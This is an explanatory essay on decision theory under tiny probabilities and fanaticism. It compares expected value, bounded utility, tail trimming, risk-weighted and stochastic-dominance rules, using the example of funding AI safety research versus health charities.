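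Barrett (2024) responds to the chain in *In Defence of Moderation* by comparing it to a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Likewise, no single step seems to make a probability too small to matter, although some probabilities plainly are too small. On this view, Minimal Trade-Offs fails somewhere along the chain, but each trade looks good because the boundary is vague. This explains well why the trades look good, but gives little help to a funder who wants to know whether 1 in 10 million is too small to matter.

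Wilkinson thinks critics also face a problem when the values are scaled up. Suppose someone holds that no payoff with a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, but that some payoff *V* with that chance is better than saving one life for certain. If both values in the one-life comparison are multiplied by 1,000, the gamble offers 1,000 × *V* and the certain option saves 1,000 lives. The gamble is then no longer better, although the probabilities and the ratio between the values are unchanged. The critic can avoid this by denying that any payoff with that chance is better than saving even one life, or than any smaller benefit. But then, however small a gap we choose, there must be two probabilities at least that close together such that no payoff at the lower one is better than even the slightest benefit at the higher one.

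A funder who thinks timidity is correct may still be unable to act on it. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility across theories, and who prefers an option whenever it is better according to at least one theory and worse according to none. This person's scale of value must be a weighted sum of the scales of every theory they find at all credible. If one of those scales has no upper limit, the sum has none either, so the person has to be reckless.

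### What is better for each individual

Another argument for fanaticism starts from the idea that only individuals' prospects matter, so two options are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of every kind of life.

Suppose a draw has 100,000 tickets, and each ticket would bring a different group of a million people into existence, all with good lives. Suppose also that creating a million good lives is better than saving 286,000 people. The draw is then better than saving the 286,000, whichever ticket comes up. Now suppose instead that one winning ticket creates all 100,000 groups and the other tickets create nobody. Each possible person still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of existing, so the new draw is as good as the old one. A 1 in 100,000 chance of creating 100 billion good lives is therefore better than saving the 286,000. The same reasoning works for any number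 of tickets and doesn't use expected value.

A funder with a person-affecting view will reject the argument at the start, because it treats new lives as a benefit that can outweigh saving existing ones. The principle about individual chances is also open to doubt. In one thought experiment, humanity has retreated to 100 shelters before a disaster. One plan would save exactly one shelter, chosen by lot. Another has a 1% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves none. Everyone has a 1% chance of survival under either plan, yet it seems reasonable to prefer the first, which guarantees humanity's survival. If so, how people's fates are correlated matters as well as each person's chances, and the new draw may be worse than the old one.

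### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's strongest arguments concern parts of the world that the funder can't affect. Philosophers have long criticised theories that make the case for having a child today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. A theory that aims to raise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives has this problem. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar objection.

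The dependence on past value is most obvious for a donor who thinks that each extra life counts for less in a world that already contains a great deal of value. A fixed amount of past value can change how this donor ranks two options, so the donor would need to know how much value there was in, for example, ancient Egypt before choosing between a safe bet and a long shot.

Uncertainty about the past can change critics' ranking of options even if they insist that fixed amounts never matter, because of stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone agrees that a dominant option is better. Barrett illustrates the problem with five equally likely cases. The gamble's chance is 20%, which isn't tiny, to keep the table short.

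| Lives | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe bet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Past, whatever you choose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gamble plus past | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe bet plus past | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the past included, both options have a one in five chance of each of the totals 1, 2, 3 and 4 lives. In the remaining one in five cases, the gamble totals 1,000 lives and the safe bet only 5, so the gamble is better. A person who would choose the safe bet when leaving out the past must switch to the gamble once they include it, even though they can't change the past.

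The past in this table depends on whether the gamble pays off. Wilkinson reaches the same result with a past that is unrelated to the gamble, provided that the funder is uncertain enough about its value. His example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which very extreme values remain fairly likely. If the choice is between saving 286,000 lives for certain and a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a sufficiently vast number, the funder is uncertain enough if half of the distribution lies more than 28.6 billion lives from the middle.

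The Indology objection adds the possibility of resolving the uncertainty. Archaeologists know less about the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society, than about ancient Egypt. Suppose that a funder is uncertain about the value of life there in the way just described, and that years of study would reveal it exactly. Whatever the study found, a critic of fanaticism who thinks that fixed amounts never matter would then choose the safe bet. Until the study is finished, stochastic dominance requires the critic to choose the gamble, even though they already know that they would reject it afterwards. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

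### The intuitive case against fanaticism

Barrett describes a donor who can save 1,000 lives for certain through a malaria charity, or pay for research that has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of leading to 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives but will almost certainly achieve nothing. Barrett thinks that the charity is plainly better, and that it would take extremely strong arguments to show otherwise.

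Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett answers that his conviction isn't just a first impression, because it grows stronger the more he thinks about it. The experiments give us reason to distrust someone who dismisses a 1 in 100,000 chance out of hand. They are less relevant to a chance of 1 in 10¹⁸, where the objection is that people reach the wrong answer even when they calculate correctly.

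### A gamble better than all its outcomes

The St Petersburg gamble gives critics an argument that doesn't rely on intuition about particular cases. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first flip, the gamble saves 2 lives, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on, doubling each time. The expected number of lives is

**½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …**

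which is infinite. A funder who maximises expected value should therefore prefer the gamble to any finite number of lives, including every number that the gamble could possibly save.

Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism leads to the same result without expected value. For any good outcome, fanaticism implies that there is a second outcome so much better that a ½ chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third such that a ¼ chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that gives each of these outcomes its chance is better than every one of them. This violates the principle that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. If A and B are both this gamble, the principle implies that the gamble is better than itself.

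Someone with such preferences is open to a money pump, a series of offers that leaves them certainly worse off than they could have been. It works as follows:

1. A funder can choose between two gambles on the same blue coin. The plain gamble saves 4, 8, 16 lives and so on, depending on how many flips it takes. The double gamble saves exactly twice as many in every case.
2. There is a catch. If the funder picks the double gamble, they will see the result and may then exchange it for a new gamble on a green coin, which saves 2, 4, 8 lives and so on.
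3. Whatever the result, it will be a finite number, and the funder prefers the green gamble to any finite number. They will therefore always make the exchange.
4. A funder who thinks ahead sees that picking the double gamble means ending up with the green one.
5. The plain gamble is better than the green one, because it saves twice as many lives at every level of probability.
6. The funder therefore picks the plain gamble. However the blue coin falls, they save half as many lives as they would have saved by picking the double gamble and keeping the result.

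Fanatics could resolve beforehand to keep the result, but they would later have to act against their own preference. They could also reply that nobody can offer a gamble with unlimited payoffs, but they would have to be completely certain of this, because Beckstead and Thomas argue that a fanatic is likely to prefer even the smallest chance of facing such a gamble to any finite good.

Barrett admits that people who ignore small probabilities are open to money pumps too. In his example, there is a 10% chance that two boxes are both winners. If they are, the risky box has an even chance of containing $1 million or nothing, and the safe box contains $1,000. If they aren't, the risky box contains $20 and the safe one $10. A person who ignores chances of 5% or less disregards the million, values the risky box at $20 and the safe one at $109, and will pay a little to get the safe one. Once they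 learn whether the boxes are winners, they prefer the risky box either way, and pay again to swap for a box they could have had for free at the start.

Barrett also uses the St Petersburg gamble to answer the argument from ancient Egypt, drawing on work by Jeffrey Russell. Suppose a pointer is equally likely to land left or right. The left-hand gamble saves 2 lives if the pointer lands left. If it lands right, the gamble saves 4, 8, 16 or more lives, depending on coin tosses. A mirror-image gamble uses the same pointer and coin but swaps left and right. The two gambles are equally good because they have the same chance of saving any given number of lives. Now suppose that a past is added to each gamble, and that the value of this past exactly matches that of the left-hand gamble.

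| Probability | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand gamble plus past | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Mirror image plus past | 6 | 10 | 18 | … |

The mirror image is now better by 2 lives at every level. Adding the same past to two equally good gambles has made one better than the other. The example doesn't assume that fanaticism is false. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and puts no limit on value must therefore let things they can't affect influence some of their rankings.

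A fanatic can reply that this happens only with gambles that have infinitely many possible outcomes, whereas their critics run into trouble even with ordinary ones. Barrett thinks this restriction abandons the reason behind the objection. If the past is irrelevant because we can't change it, it should be irrelevant in every case, and nobody can completely rule out that some ancient Egyptian's welfare depended on a St Petersburg gamble. He seems right that Wilkinson can't treat dependence on the past as absurd in itself, but the critics' rankings still depend on it far more often.

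### Infinite values

All the futures considered so far contain a finite number of lives, but nobody can be completely sure that infinitely many are impossible. Beckstead and Thomas show that someone who accepts fanaticism must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. For example, fanaticism implies that a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of some large enough finite number of good lives is better than 10¹⁴ good lives for certain. Infinitely many good lives are better than that finite number, so the same chance of infinitely many must also be better than the certain 10¹⁴.

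Possibilities of infinite value would then outweigh any finite long-run benefit, just as the long-run benefit outweighed the benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson imagines speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the very distant future and might support infinitely many blissful lives. If this research had even a slightly better chance than AI safety of leading to infinite value, a fanatic would have to prefer it, whatever AI safety could do for the next million years. The formula for the expected benefit also stops being useful, because if *L* is infinite, *d* × *L* is infinite for every *d* above zero. A project that lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 then scores the same as one that lowers it by 1 in 10³⁰.

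Infinite values might change practice less than this suggests. Beckstead and Thomas, following Bostrom, observe that helping humanity to survive and flourish may also be the best way to reach infinite value, since our descendants would be better placed to find out how. AI safety could then keep its priority, but for a strange reason. By the same logic, the main reason not to smoke might be that you could live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration. Seeking infinite value could also conflict with helping humanity flourish. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible but spend nearly everything looking for it when they could have built a utopia.

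### What each side must give up

| Argument | Who must give something up | What they must give up |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of lotteries | Critics of fanaticism | Minimal Trade-Offs, or transitivity |
| Individual chances | Critics | The principle that equal chances for everyone make two options equally good, or the claim that enough new good lives outweigh any loss |
| Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley | Critics | The irrelevance of what we can't affect, or stochastic dominance |
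| St Petersburg gamble | Fanatics | The principle that an option is better if it beats every outcome of the other |
| Infinite values | Fanatics | The ability of finite goods to outweigh a tiny chance of infinite ones |

Of the things critics must give up, Minimal Trade-Offs seems the easiest to do without. Wilkinson himself says denying it has no obvious problems beyond clashing with intuition. Fanatics have a harder time with infinite values, because restricting a principle to finite cases doesn't help someone who can't rule out infinite ones.

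Greaves and MacAskill regard the charge of fanaticism as one of the more plausible ways their case for strong longtermism could fail, and they don't claim to have settled it. They point to problems with the alternatives, but also argue that the probabilities may not be small enough for the dispute to matter, at least for society as a whole. Nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a cycle helmet to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the probability in the running example, 1 in 100,000, is ten times larger.

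The seat-belt example shows that such probabilities are large enough to count, but not that they can outweigh a great and nearly certain good. Someone who wears a seat belt gives up almost nothing, whereas if the money goes to the research, 286,000 people die whom the charities would have saved. The comparison also leaves out the chance that a long future follows. A funder who needs the million years in the first table to justify the research is relying on a probability of 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the seat-belt risk.

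Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about individual donors. The donor with $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, 10,000 times smaller than the seat-belt risk.

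## Decision rules that limit tiny probabilities, and what they recommend

A funder who thinks that a 1 in 100,000 chance shouldn't outweigh 286,000 nearly certain lives needs a rule that limits how much small probabilities count. Philosophers have proposed several, and most work as intended on a gamble that offers a tiny chance of a prize and otherwise nothing. The research in the running example differs because it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.099%, and humanity most likely survives either way, so several of the rules still favour it.

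### Bounded utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, lets people convert value into utility before multiplying by probabilities. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. Saving 100 people for certain then has an expected utility of 10, and a 50% chance of saving 300 has an expected utility of about 8.7, so they choose to save the 100, although the gamble saves 150 on average. If utility is bounded, meaning that it has upper and lower limits, a tiny probability of a good outcome can add only a tiny amount of expected utility, however good the outcome is.

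Suppose a funder uses

**utility = x ÷ (x + 1 trillion)**

where *x* is the number of good lives from now on. The ceiling is 1, and a trillion lives get halfway there. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, survival has a utility of 0.99 and catastrophe a utility of 0. Raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 therefore gains about 10 millionths of a point. The 286,000 people whom the charities save would almost certainly live in a world already close to the ceiling, where they add very little. Even if they count in full when a catastrophe follows, the charities gain only about 0.0003 millionths of a point. The research comes out 32,000 times as good as the charities, compared with 3,500 times on expected value.

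So the ceiling increases the research's lead ninefold, although it should have restrained the long-run calculation. Tarsney (2023) gives the general reason in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. If the world will probably be very good, a sure improvement will probably add little, because total value will already be near the ceiling. Even a small cut in extinction risk, however, reduces the chance of losing nearly all of that value.

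The charities score higher than the research if the funder applies the ceiling to their own contribution instead of to the whole world. With the halfway point at a billion lives saved by the funder, the charities score about 29 times as high, and they stay ahead if the halfway point is below about 28.6 billion. But the ranking then depends on how much good this funder does instead of how well things turn out, and Tarsney objects that we should ultimately care about how things turn out.

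The main drawback of bounded utility is extreme caution near the upper bound. If the funder above were sure of a future with 10¹⁴ good lives, they would refuse to trade it for a 99% chance of a future a million times larger and a 1% chance of extinction. They would still refuse however large the alternative future was.

### Ignoring improbable states or outcomes

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended the idea. The simplest version treats every probability below a threshold as zero. This fails in a fair lottery with a billion tickets, where a threshold of one in a million would rule out every result. More careful versions ignore possibilities that are many times less probable than the most likely one, or ignore the least likely ones up to some total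 probability.

The rule's recommendation depends on whether the funder applies it to states of the world or to outcomes. Three states matter in the running example: no catastrophe threatens (99.9%), a catastrophe happens despite the research (0.099%), or the research prevents one (0.001%). A funder who ignores states with a probability below 1 in 10,000 ignores the only state in which the research helps, and so gives to the charities. If the funder applies the same threshold to outcomes, the only two, survival and catastrophe, both have probabilities well above 1 in 10,000, so neither is ignored and the research keeps its full expected value.

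The result also depends on how finely the funder divides the possibilities. If the 0.1% risk is spread evenly over a century, the probability of a catastrophe in any particular year is 1 in 100,000. If the funder treated each year as a separate outcome, the rule would ignore the entire risk. This sensitivity to description is the rule's main weakness. In its simple form, the rule also gives no reason to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, even when doing so is free. And because small risks add up, a society that ignores 300,000 independent risks of 1 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of suffering at least one of the disasters.

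Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* justifies the practice differently. It argues that our evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes any definite probability, so rounding to zero is a judgment about the evidence and not an exception to expected value. This is reasonable for a future of 10⁴⁵ lives. It is less persuasive for the running example, because the 1 in 100,000 is the product of two larger numbers, 0.1% and 1%. The evidence for the 1% is very poor, but if it can't distinguish 1% from zero, it probably can't distinguish 1% from 3% either.

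### Trimming the tails

Tail trimming avoids the problem of description. The funder ranks each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share at each end, such as the worst and best 0.01%. In one version, the funder replaces each ignored outcome with the nearest remaining one, then calculates expected value as usual.

This removes improbable utopias from the calculation. The funder in the earlier example gives a one in a billion chance to a full Solar System with 10²⁷ lives, and a 1% chance to a million years on Earth. They would now treat the Solar System future as if it were the million years on Earth. The expected number of lives saved by the research would fall from 10 trillion to about 10.6 million, which is still 37 times as many as the charities would save.

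Trimming affects the catastrophe itself only if the catastrophe is improbable enough to lie in the tail, so it helps the charities only when the funder already thinks catastrophe is unlikely. With a baseline risk of 0.1%, trimming 0.01% leaves most of the risk in place, and the cut from 0.1% to 0.099% counts in full. Trimming 1% removes the catastrophe from both options, so the research seems to achieve nothing. But if the baseline is 10%, trimming 1% makes no difference to the value of the research. Tarsney uses a baseline of 50%, and someone deciding what to sacrifice for a tiny reduction from there would reach the same answer using trimmed or ordinary expected value.

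Its main drawback is that people who use it can pay for a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Under the independence principle, mixing two options with the same third possibility, in the same proportions, shouldn't change which of the two is better. The rule breaks this principle because mixing can move an outcome into or out of the trimmed tail.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets people care more about how bad things could get without ignoring anything. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

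**score = worst outcome + r(p₁) × first improvement + r(p₂) × next improvement + …**

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the score is the expected value. A risk-averse person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², so a 50% chance of saving 300 lives would score 0.25 × 300 = 75 instead of 150.

In the running example, squaring the probability of survival favors the research. The research raises that probability from 0.999 to 0.99901, which raises its square by about 2 in 100,000, twice the increase in the probability itself. On the restricted estimate, the research scores 2 billion lives, 7,000 times the charities' 286,000. A risk-averse person wants to reduce a small chance of disaster when a good outcome is otherwise likely.

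Risk aversion has the opposite effect on unlikely utopias. The scores below are for the funder who assigns a one in a billion chance to a full Solar System.

| What the money might secure | Expected lives | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 82,000 | 164,000 |
| Births in the next thousand years | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Births in the rest of a million years | 10 million | 200,000 |
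| A full Solar System | 10 trillion | 20,000 |

The research still scores about three times as high as the charities, but the Solar System now contributes the least. This is close to what many critics of the long-run calculation want. But it isn't a real limit, because with 10⁴⁵ lives at stake instead of 10²⁷, the last row would dominate again.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used Buchak's theory to argue that risk aversion can count against preventing extinction. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst case, which may be a long future full of misery rather than extinction. Suppose that if humanity survives this century, there is a 1% chance of 10¹⁴ good lives and a 0.2% chance of 10¹⁴ equally bad ones. Otherwise, people alive today live out their lives and nothing much follows. In expected value, the research does about 8.1 million lives' worth of good. With squared probabilities,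 it does about 3.6 million lives' worth of harm, so by this rule making extinction slightly more likely would be better than funding vitamin A. The result reverses because a small increase in the chance of the good future counts for only a fiftieth of its expected value, while the same increase in the chance of the bad one counts for about twice its expected value.

The argument works only if the vast futures are unlikely. If survival brings a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of an equally bad one, the same rule gives the research a score of about 240 million, slightly above its expected value of 200 million. Pettigrew's conclusion may therefore hold for risk-averse funders who think both utopia and hell are unlikely, but it doesn't follow from risk aversion alone.

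Like tail trimming, risk-weighted utility breaks the independence principle. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, also objects that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always maximising expected value, because good and bad luck tend to even out. This objection is more convincing for health programmes than for AI safety grants, which mostly succeed or fail together.

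### Always choosing the sure improvement

The rules above guarantee that a large sure benefit beats a tiny shift in probability only if the funder ignores improbable states. Tarsney describes another rule that guarantees this, called quantile discounting. The funder again lines up the outcomes from worst to best, but compares the charities and the research at each percentile. If the charities are better at nearly every percentile and the research is better in only a tiny range, the funder chooses the charities, however much better the research is there.

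In the running example, the charities add 286,000 lives at every percentile. The research does better only between 0.099% and 0.1%, where it replaces a catastrophe with survival. A funder who disregards ranges narrower than 1 in 10,000 therefore gives to the charities, whatever the baseline and however large the future.

The table shows the research's score as a multiple of the charities' score. All the figures use the restricted estimate and an absolute risk reduction of 1 in 100,000.

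| Rule | Baseline risk 0.1% | Baseline risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Utility bounded for the whole world, halfway at a trillion lives | 32,000 | 69 |
| Ignoring states below 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimming 0.01% at each end | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Trimming 1% at each end | 0 | 3,500 |
| Risk-weighted, squared probabilities | 7,000 | 3,500 |
| Quantile discounting at 1 in 10,000 | Charities preferred | Charities preferred |

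### How the sure improvement leads in a circle

Tarsney shows that always preferring the sure improvement has a serious drawback. To keep the table short, suppose that a funder treats a 25% shift in probability as too small to outweigh a sure gain of one unit of value. The table gives the value in each of four equally likely cases.

| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
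| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each move down the table adds 1 in every case, then subtracts 5 in one case. The funder prefers B to A because B offers a sure gain along with a 25% chance of a loss. For the same reason, they prefer C to B, D to C and E to D. But E gives 4 in every case and A gives 5, so the funder must also prefer A to E, and their preferences form a cycle.

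A smaller threshold only makes the circle longer. At 1 in 100,000, the table needs 100,000 cases and as many moves. If one unit is the 286,000 lives that the charities save with $1 billion, each move saves 286,000 people for certain and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 28.6 billion lives, the loss at which the research and the charities tie in expected value. A funder who makes every move is certain to end up 286,000 lives worse off than at the start.

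The argument uses only three assumptions: any outcome could be a little better, a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and preferences shouldn't be circular. Someone could deny the second by capping utility, for instance at a trillion long and happy lives, and treating all improvements beyond the cap as worthless. Tarsney finds this implausible. He takes accepting circular preferences more seriously, since a circle of 100,000 steps would be hard for anyone to exploit, but he still thinks the drawbacks are too great.

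He compares the result to one of Derek Parfit's arguments about sharing benefits. Suppose we can repeatedly choose between giving one person an extra year of life and giving each of a million people an extra minute. Giving the year seems better every time. But if we choose the year a million times, once for each person, everyone gains one year, when choosing the minutes every time would have given everyone almost two.

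### What rationality permits

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that a rational person may take a range of attitudes to tiny probabilities, but not either extreme. The cycle rules out a general policy of preferring sure improvements to tiny shifts, and the money pump built on the St Petersburg gamble rules out full fanaticism. Between these extremes, a person may maximise any bounded utility that rises with value. They may also have gaps in their preferences, neither preferring one option to the other nor regarding the two as equally good.

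Gaps seem to allow a different mistake. Suppose a funder has no preference between vitamin A, which saves 286,000 people, and the research, and none between the research and a worse charity that saves 200,000. They could switch from vitamin A to the research and then to the worse charity, saving 86,000 fewer people for no benefit. Tarsney's solution is to rule out any plan that another available plan clearly beats, so a funder who has given up vitamin A for the research must not then switch to the worse charity.

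The same idea keeps a funder from going in a circle. Once they have moved from A to D in the table, they treat those choices as settling their preferences. They now rank D at least as high as A, and A above E, so they refuse to move from D to E. They can act like a firm opponent of fanaticism for a long time, and need to stop only when another step would make the whole sequence a sure loss.

On this view, a funder may rationally choose either the research or the charities. That fits many people's intuitions, but it gives little guidance. It also conflicts with the common intuition that it is plainly irrational to gamble a very good future on a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a better one.

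### How background uncertainty can favour the long shot

Tarsney argues that in practice rationality leaves less freedom than this, because we are very uncertain about the value of things we can't affect. His earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018), gives the example of a young person choosing an investment fund for her pension. She cares about her total wealth at 65, which is her shares plus everything else she will own. She doesn't know what the rest will be worth, and her choice of fund won't affect it. Similarly, someone who cares about the total value in the world has to add the good they do to an unknown amount of value elsewhere, including the lives of past people and animals and perhaps distant aliens.

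As in the argument from ancient Egypt, this background uncertainty can make a long shot stochastically dominant. The charities' 286,000 lives raise the total to any given level of value only if the background falls short of that level by fewer than 286,000 lives, which is very unlikely if the background could vary by trillions. If the research succeeds, it makes up even an enormous shortfall.

Suppose that the background follows a Cauchy distribution with an interquartile range (the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles) of a trillion (10¹²) lives, and that the research has a 1 in 100,000 chance of securing 10¹⁴ lives. The table shows how much each option raises the probability of reaching various levels of total value, measured from the middle of the background distribution.

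| Level of total value | Increase from the charities, in chances per billion | Increase from the research, in chances per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion below the middle | 0.5 | 145 |
| 1 trillion below | 36 | 1,460 |
| The middle | 182 | 4,980 |
| 1 trillion above | 36 | 8,500 |
| 100 trillion above | 0.005 | 4,980 |

The research gives a better chance of reaching every level of total value. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and wants as much total value as possible must therefore choose it, whether they maximise expected value, use a bounded utility function, or ignore the tails except to break ties. If the spread were only a billion lives, neither option would dominate, because the charities would raise the chance of reaching the middle of the distribution by about 180,000 in a billion, compared with 5,000 in a billion for the research.

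When the possible payoff is very large, the research dominates if, approximately,

**probability of success > sure benefit ÷ interquartile range of background value**

This condition doesn't include the size of the payoff. If the payoff is much smaller than the spread, the condition becomes roughly that the research has the higher expected value.

### A $3,500 donation and the running example

Tarsney applies the condition to a donor with $3,500, enough to save one life through vitamin A supplements. He argues that the spread of background value is at least 10¹⁴, measured in typical present-day human lives. Past humans alone, about 10¹¹ people, would give a spread of only billions, because we know their number fairly well. Most of the uncertainty comes from past animals, which were far more numerous and whose lives may have been good or bad on average. Tarsney assumes that an average vertebrate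 counts for at least a ten-thousandth as much as a human. Dividing one life by 10¹⁴ gives a threshold of 1 in 10¹⁴.

For a cautious estimate of what the $3,500 could achieve, Tarsney starts from the superforecasters' estimate of a 1% risk of human extinction by 2100 and attributes a tenth of that risk to biotechnology. If $250 billion reduces the biotechnology risk by 1%, $3,500 lowers the risk of extinction by 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. A more optimistic guess by 80,000 Hours, that $100 billion lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, implies a reduction of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for $3,500. Tarsney then allows for a chance as low as 1 in 100 that survival leads to a vast and valuable future.

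| Estimate | Cut in risk from $3,500 | Chance of securing a vast future | Relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimate, biosecurity | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | About a seventh |
| Running example, AI safety | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 35 times |
| 80,000 Hours, all existential risks | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 350 times |

The cautious estimate is below the threshold. Tarsney replies that a donor should average over the possibilities, and that even a 1% credence in the optimistic guess raises the chance to at least 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, above the threshold. He thinks it very likely that work on existential risk dominates, but accepts that others may reasonably disagree.

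For the full $1 billion, the sure benefit is 286,000 lives, and the result depends mostly on the spread.

| Spread of background value | Probability the research needs | If success alone secures the vast future (1 in 100,000) | If that future also needs a 1 in 100 chance (1 in 10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ (about what human history alone gives) | 1 in 3,500 | Too low | Too low |
| 10¹² | 1 in 3.5 million | High enough | Too low |
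| 10¹⁴ (Tarsney's lower bound) | 1 in 350 million | High enough | High enough |

The size of the donation makes no difference as long as each dollar has the same effect, because the sure benefit and the probability of success shrink in proportion. The donor with $10,000 has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of success with the research, but would save only about three people through the charities. If the research dominates for the funder with $1 billion, it also dominates for this donor, so the argument removes the difference between large and small donors that troubled Greaves and MacAskill.

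### Where the argument stops

The condition assumes that value is additive and that every life counts equally, wherever and whenever it is lived. On a person-affecting view, the welfare of past animals isn't part of what the funder is trying to increase. It also isn't part of the goal for a funder who cares only about the difference they make, so that funder has no background value to be uncertain about.

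People who accept additive value may still find it absurd that the lives of long-dead fish should influence a donation. Wilkinson counts this dependence on remote events as a problem for critics of fanaticism, whereas Tarsney builds his argument on it. Tarsney describes a case in which the dependence seems reasonable. Humanity has to escape a doomed Earth and can build only one of two spacecraft. One works if the universe is full of other civilisations, and the other works if we are alone. These two possibilities are equally likely, so either craft gives humanity the same chance of escape. It still makes sense to choose the one that works if we are alone, because the universe then almost certainly won't be left without intelligent life. This is a good reason to think that unaffected lives can matter to a choice. But the example relies on one possibility being especially bad, and it doesn't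 show that vague uncertainty about prehistoric animals should have the same influence.

The argument also needs heavy tails. As *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* explains, we have to give substantial credence to something extremely good or bad happening in the rest of the universe, and not merely be uncertain about it. If the background followed an ordinary bell curve with a spread of 10¹², the charities would do better at levels more than about 26 standard deviations below the middle. Strict dominance would then fail, but only because of possibilities with a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A funder who chose the charities for that reason would be relying on a far smaller probability than the one they objected to.

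A more practical worry is that the background must be independent of what the research achieves, but the same unanswered questions affect both. If simple animals can suffer, the past may contain an enormous amount of bad experience, and digital minds may also be more likely to have experiences that matter. Once the two are linked, the funder can't just compare the probability with the spread. The funder must also be confident that the research lowers the risk on balance. If it is reasonable to give the research a 49% chance of helping and a 51% chance of doing equal harm, the funder can't conclude from the evidence that the research dominates.

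Stochastic dominance does not require choosing a long shot whose probability is below the threshold, however large the payoff. For the funder who relies on a full Solar System with 10²⁷ lives, the chance that the research secures that future is 1 in 100 trillion, far below the 1 in 350 million needed even with Tarsney's spread of 10¹⁴. That future accounts for nearly all of the research's expected value, but a critic of fanaticism need not accept it by itself as a reason to fund the research.

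Tarsney ends with a case from daily life. There is always a minute chance that you are an asymptomatic carrier of a new pathogen that could kill everyone if you passed it on. If the future is large enough, maximising expected value could require you to wear full protective equipment to work every day and never go to a restaurant. But these precautions probably reduce the risk too little to be dominant, so you may rationally go out to dinner.

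## Applying the results to donations, public budgets and the pace of AI

Donors to AI safety, governments that fund it and governments that slow AI down can all cite the same long-run calculation, but a ranking by expected value doesn't settle what any of them should do. That is because donors spend their own money while governments spend their citizens' taxes, and a slowdown can cause deaths by delaying useful technology.

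### From the best donation to the one a donor ought to make

Greaves and MacAskill's argument that we ought to choose the best option requires the personal sacrifice to be comparatively small, and whether it is depends on the decision. A donor who has already set aside $10,000 for charity gives up little by sending it to safety research instead of vitamin A. Deciding how much to set aside is harder, because on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the research in the running example saves one expected life per dollar. Spending $5 on coffee instead of the research would then mean saving five fewer expected lives.

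The health charities raise a similar problem, since donating the price of a $35,000 car to them would save ten lives. But they would eventually run out of cheap ways to save lives, whereas the research could become far less effective and still look worthwhile. If the next billion dollars spent on research achieved only a thousandth as much as the first, it would still save an expected million people, 3.5 times as many as the charities would save with the same money.

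Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if there is an absolute cap on the sacrifice morality can demand, rich societies and most people in them are far below it. This is a good reason to give more than people do now, but it doesn't show how much morality can demand, a question they don't try to settle.

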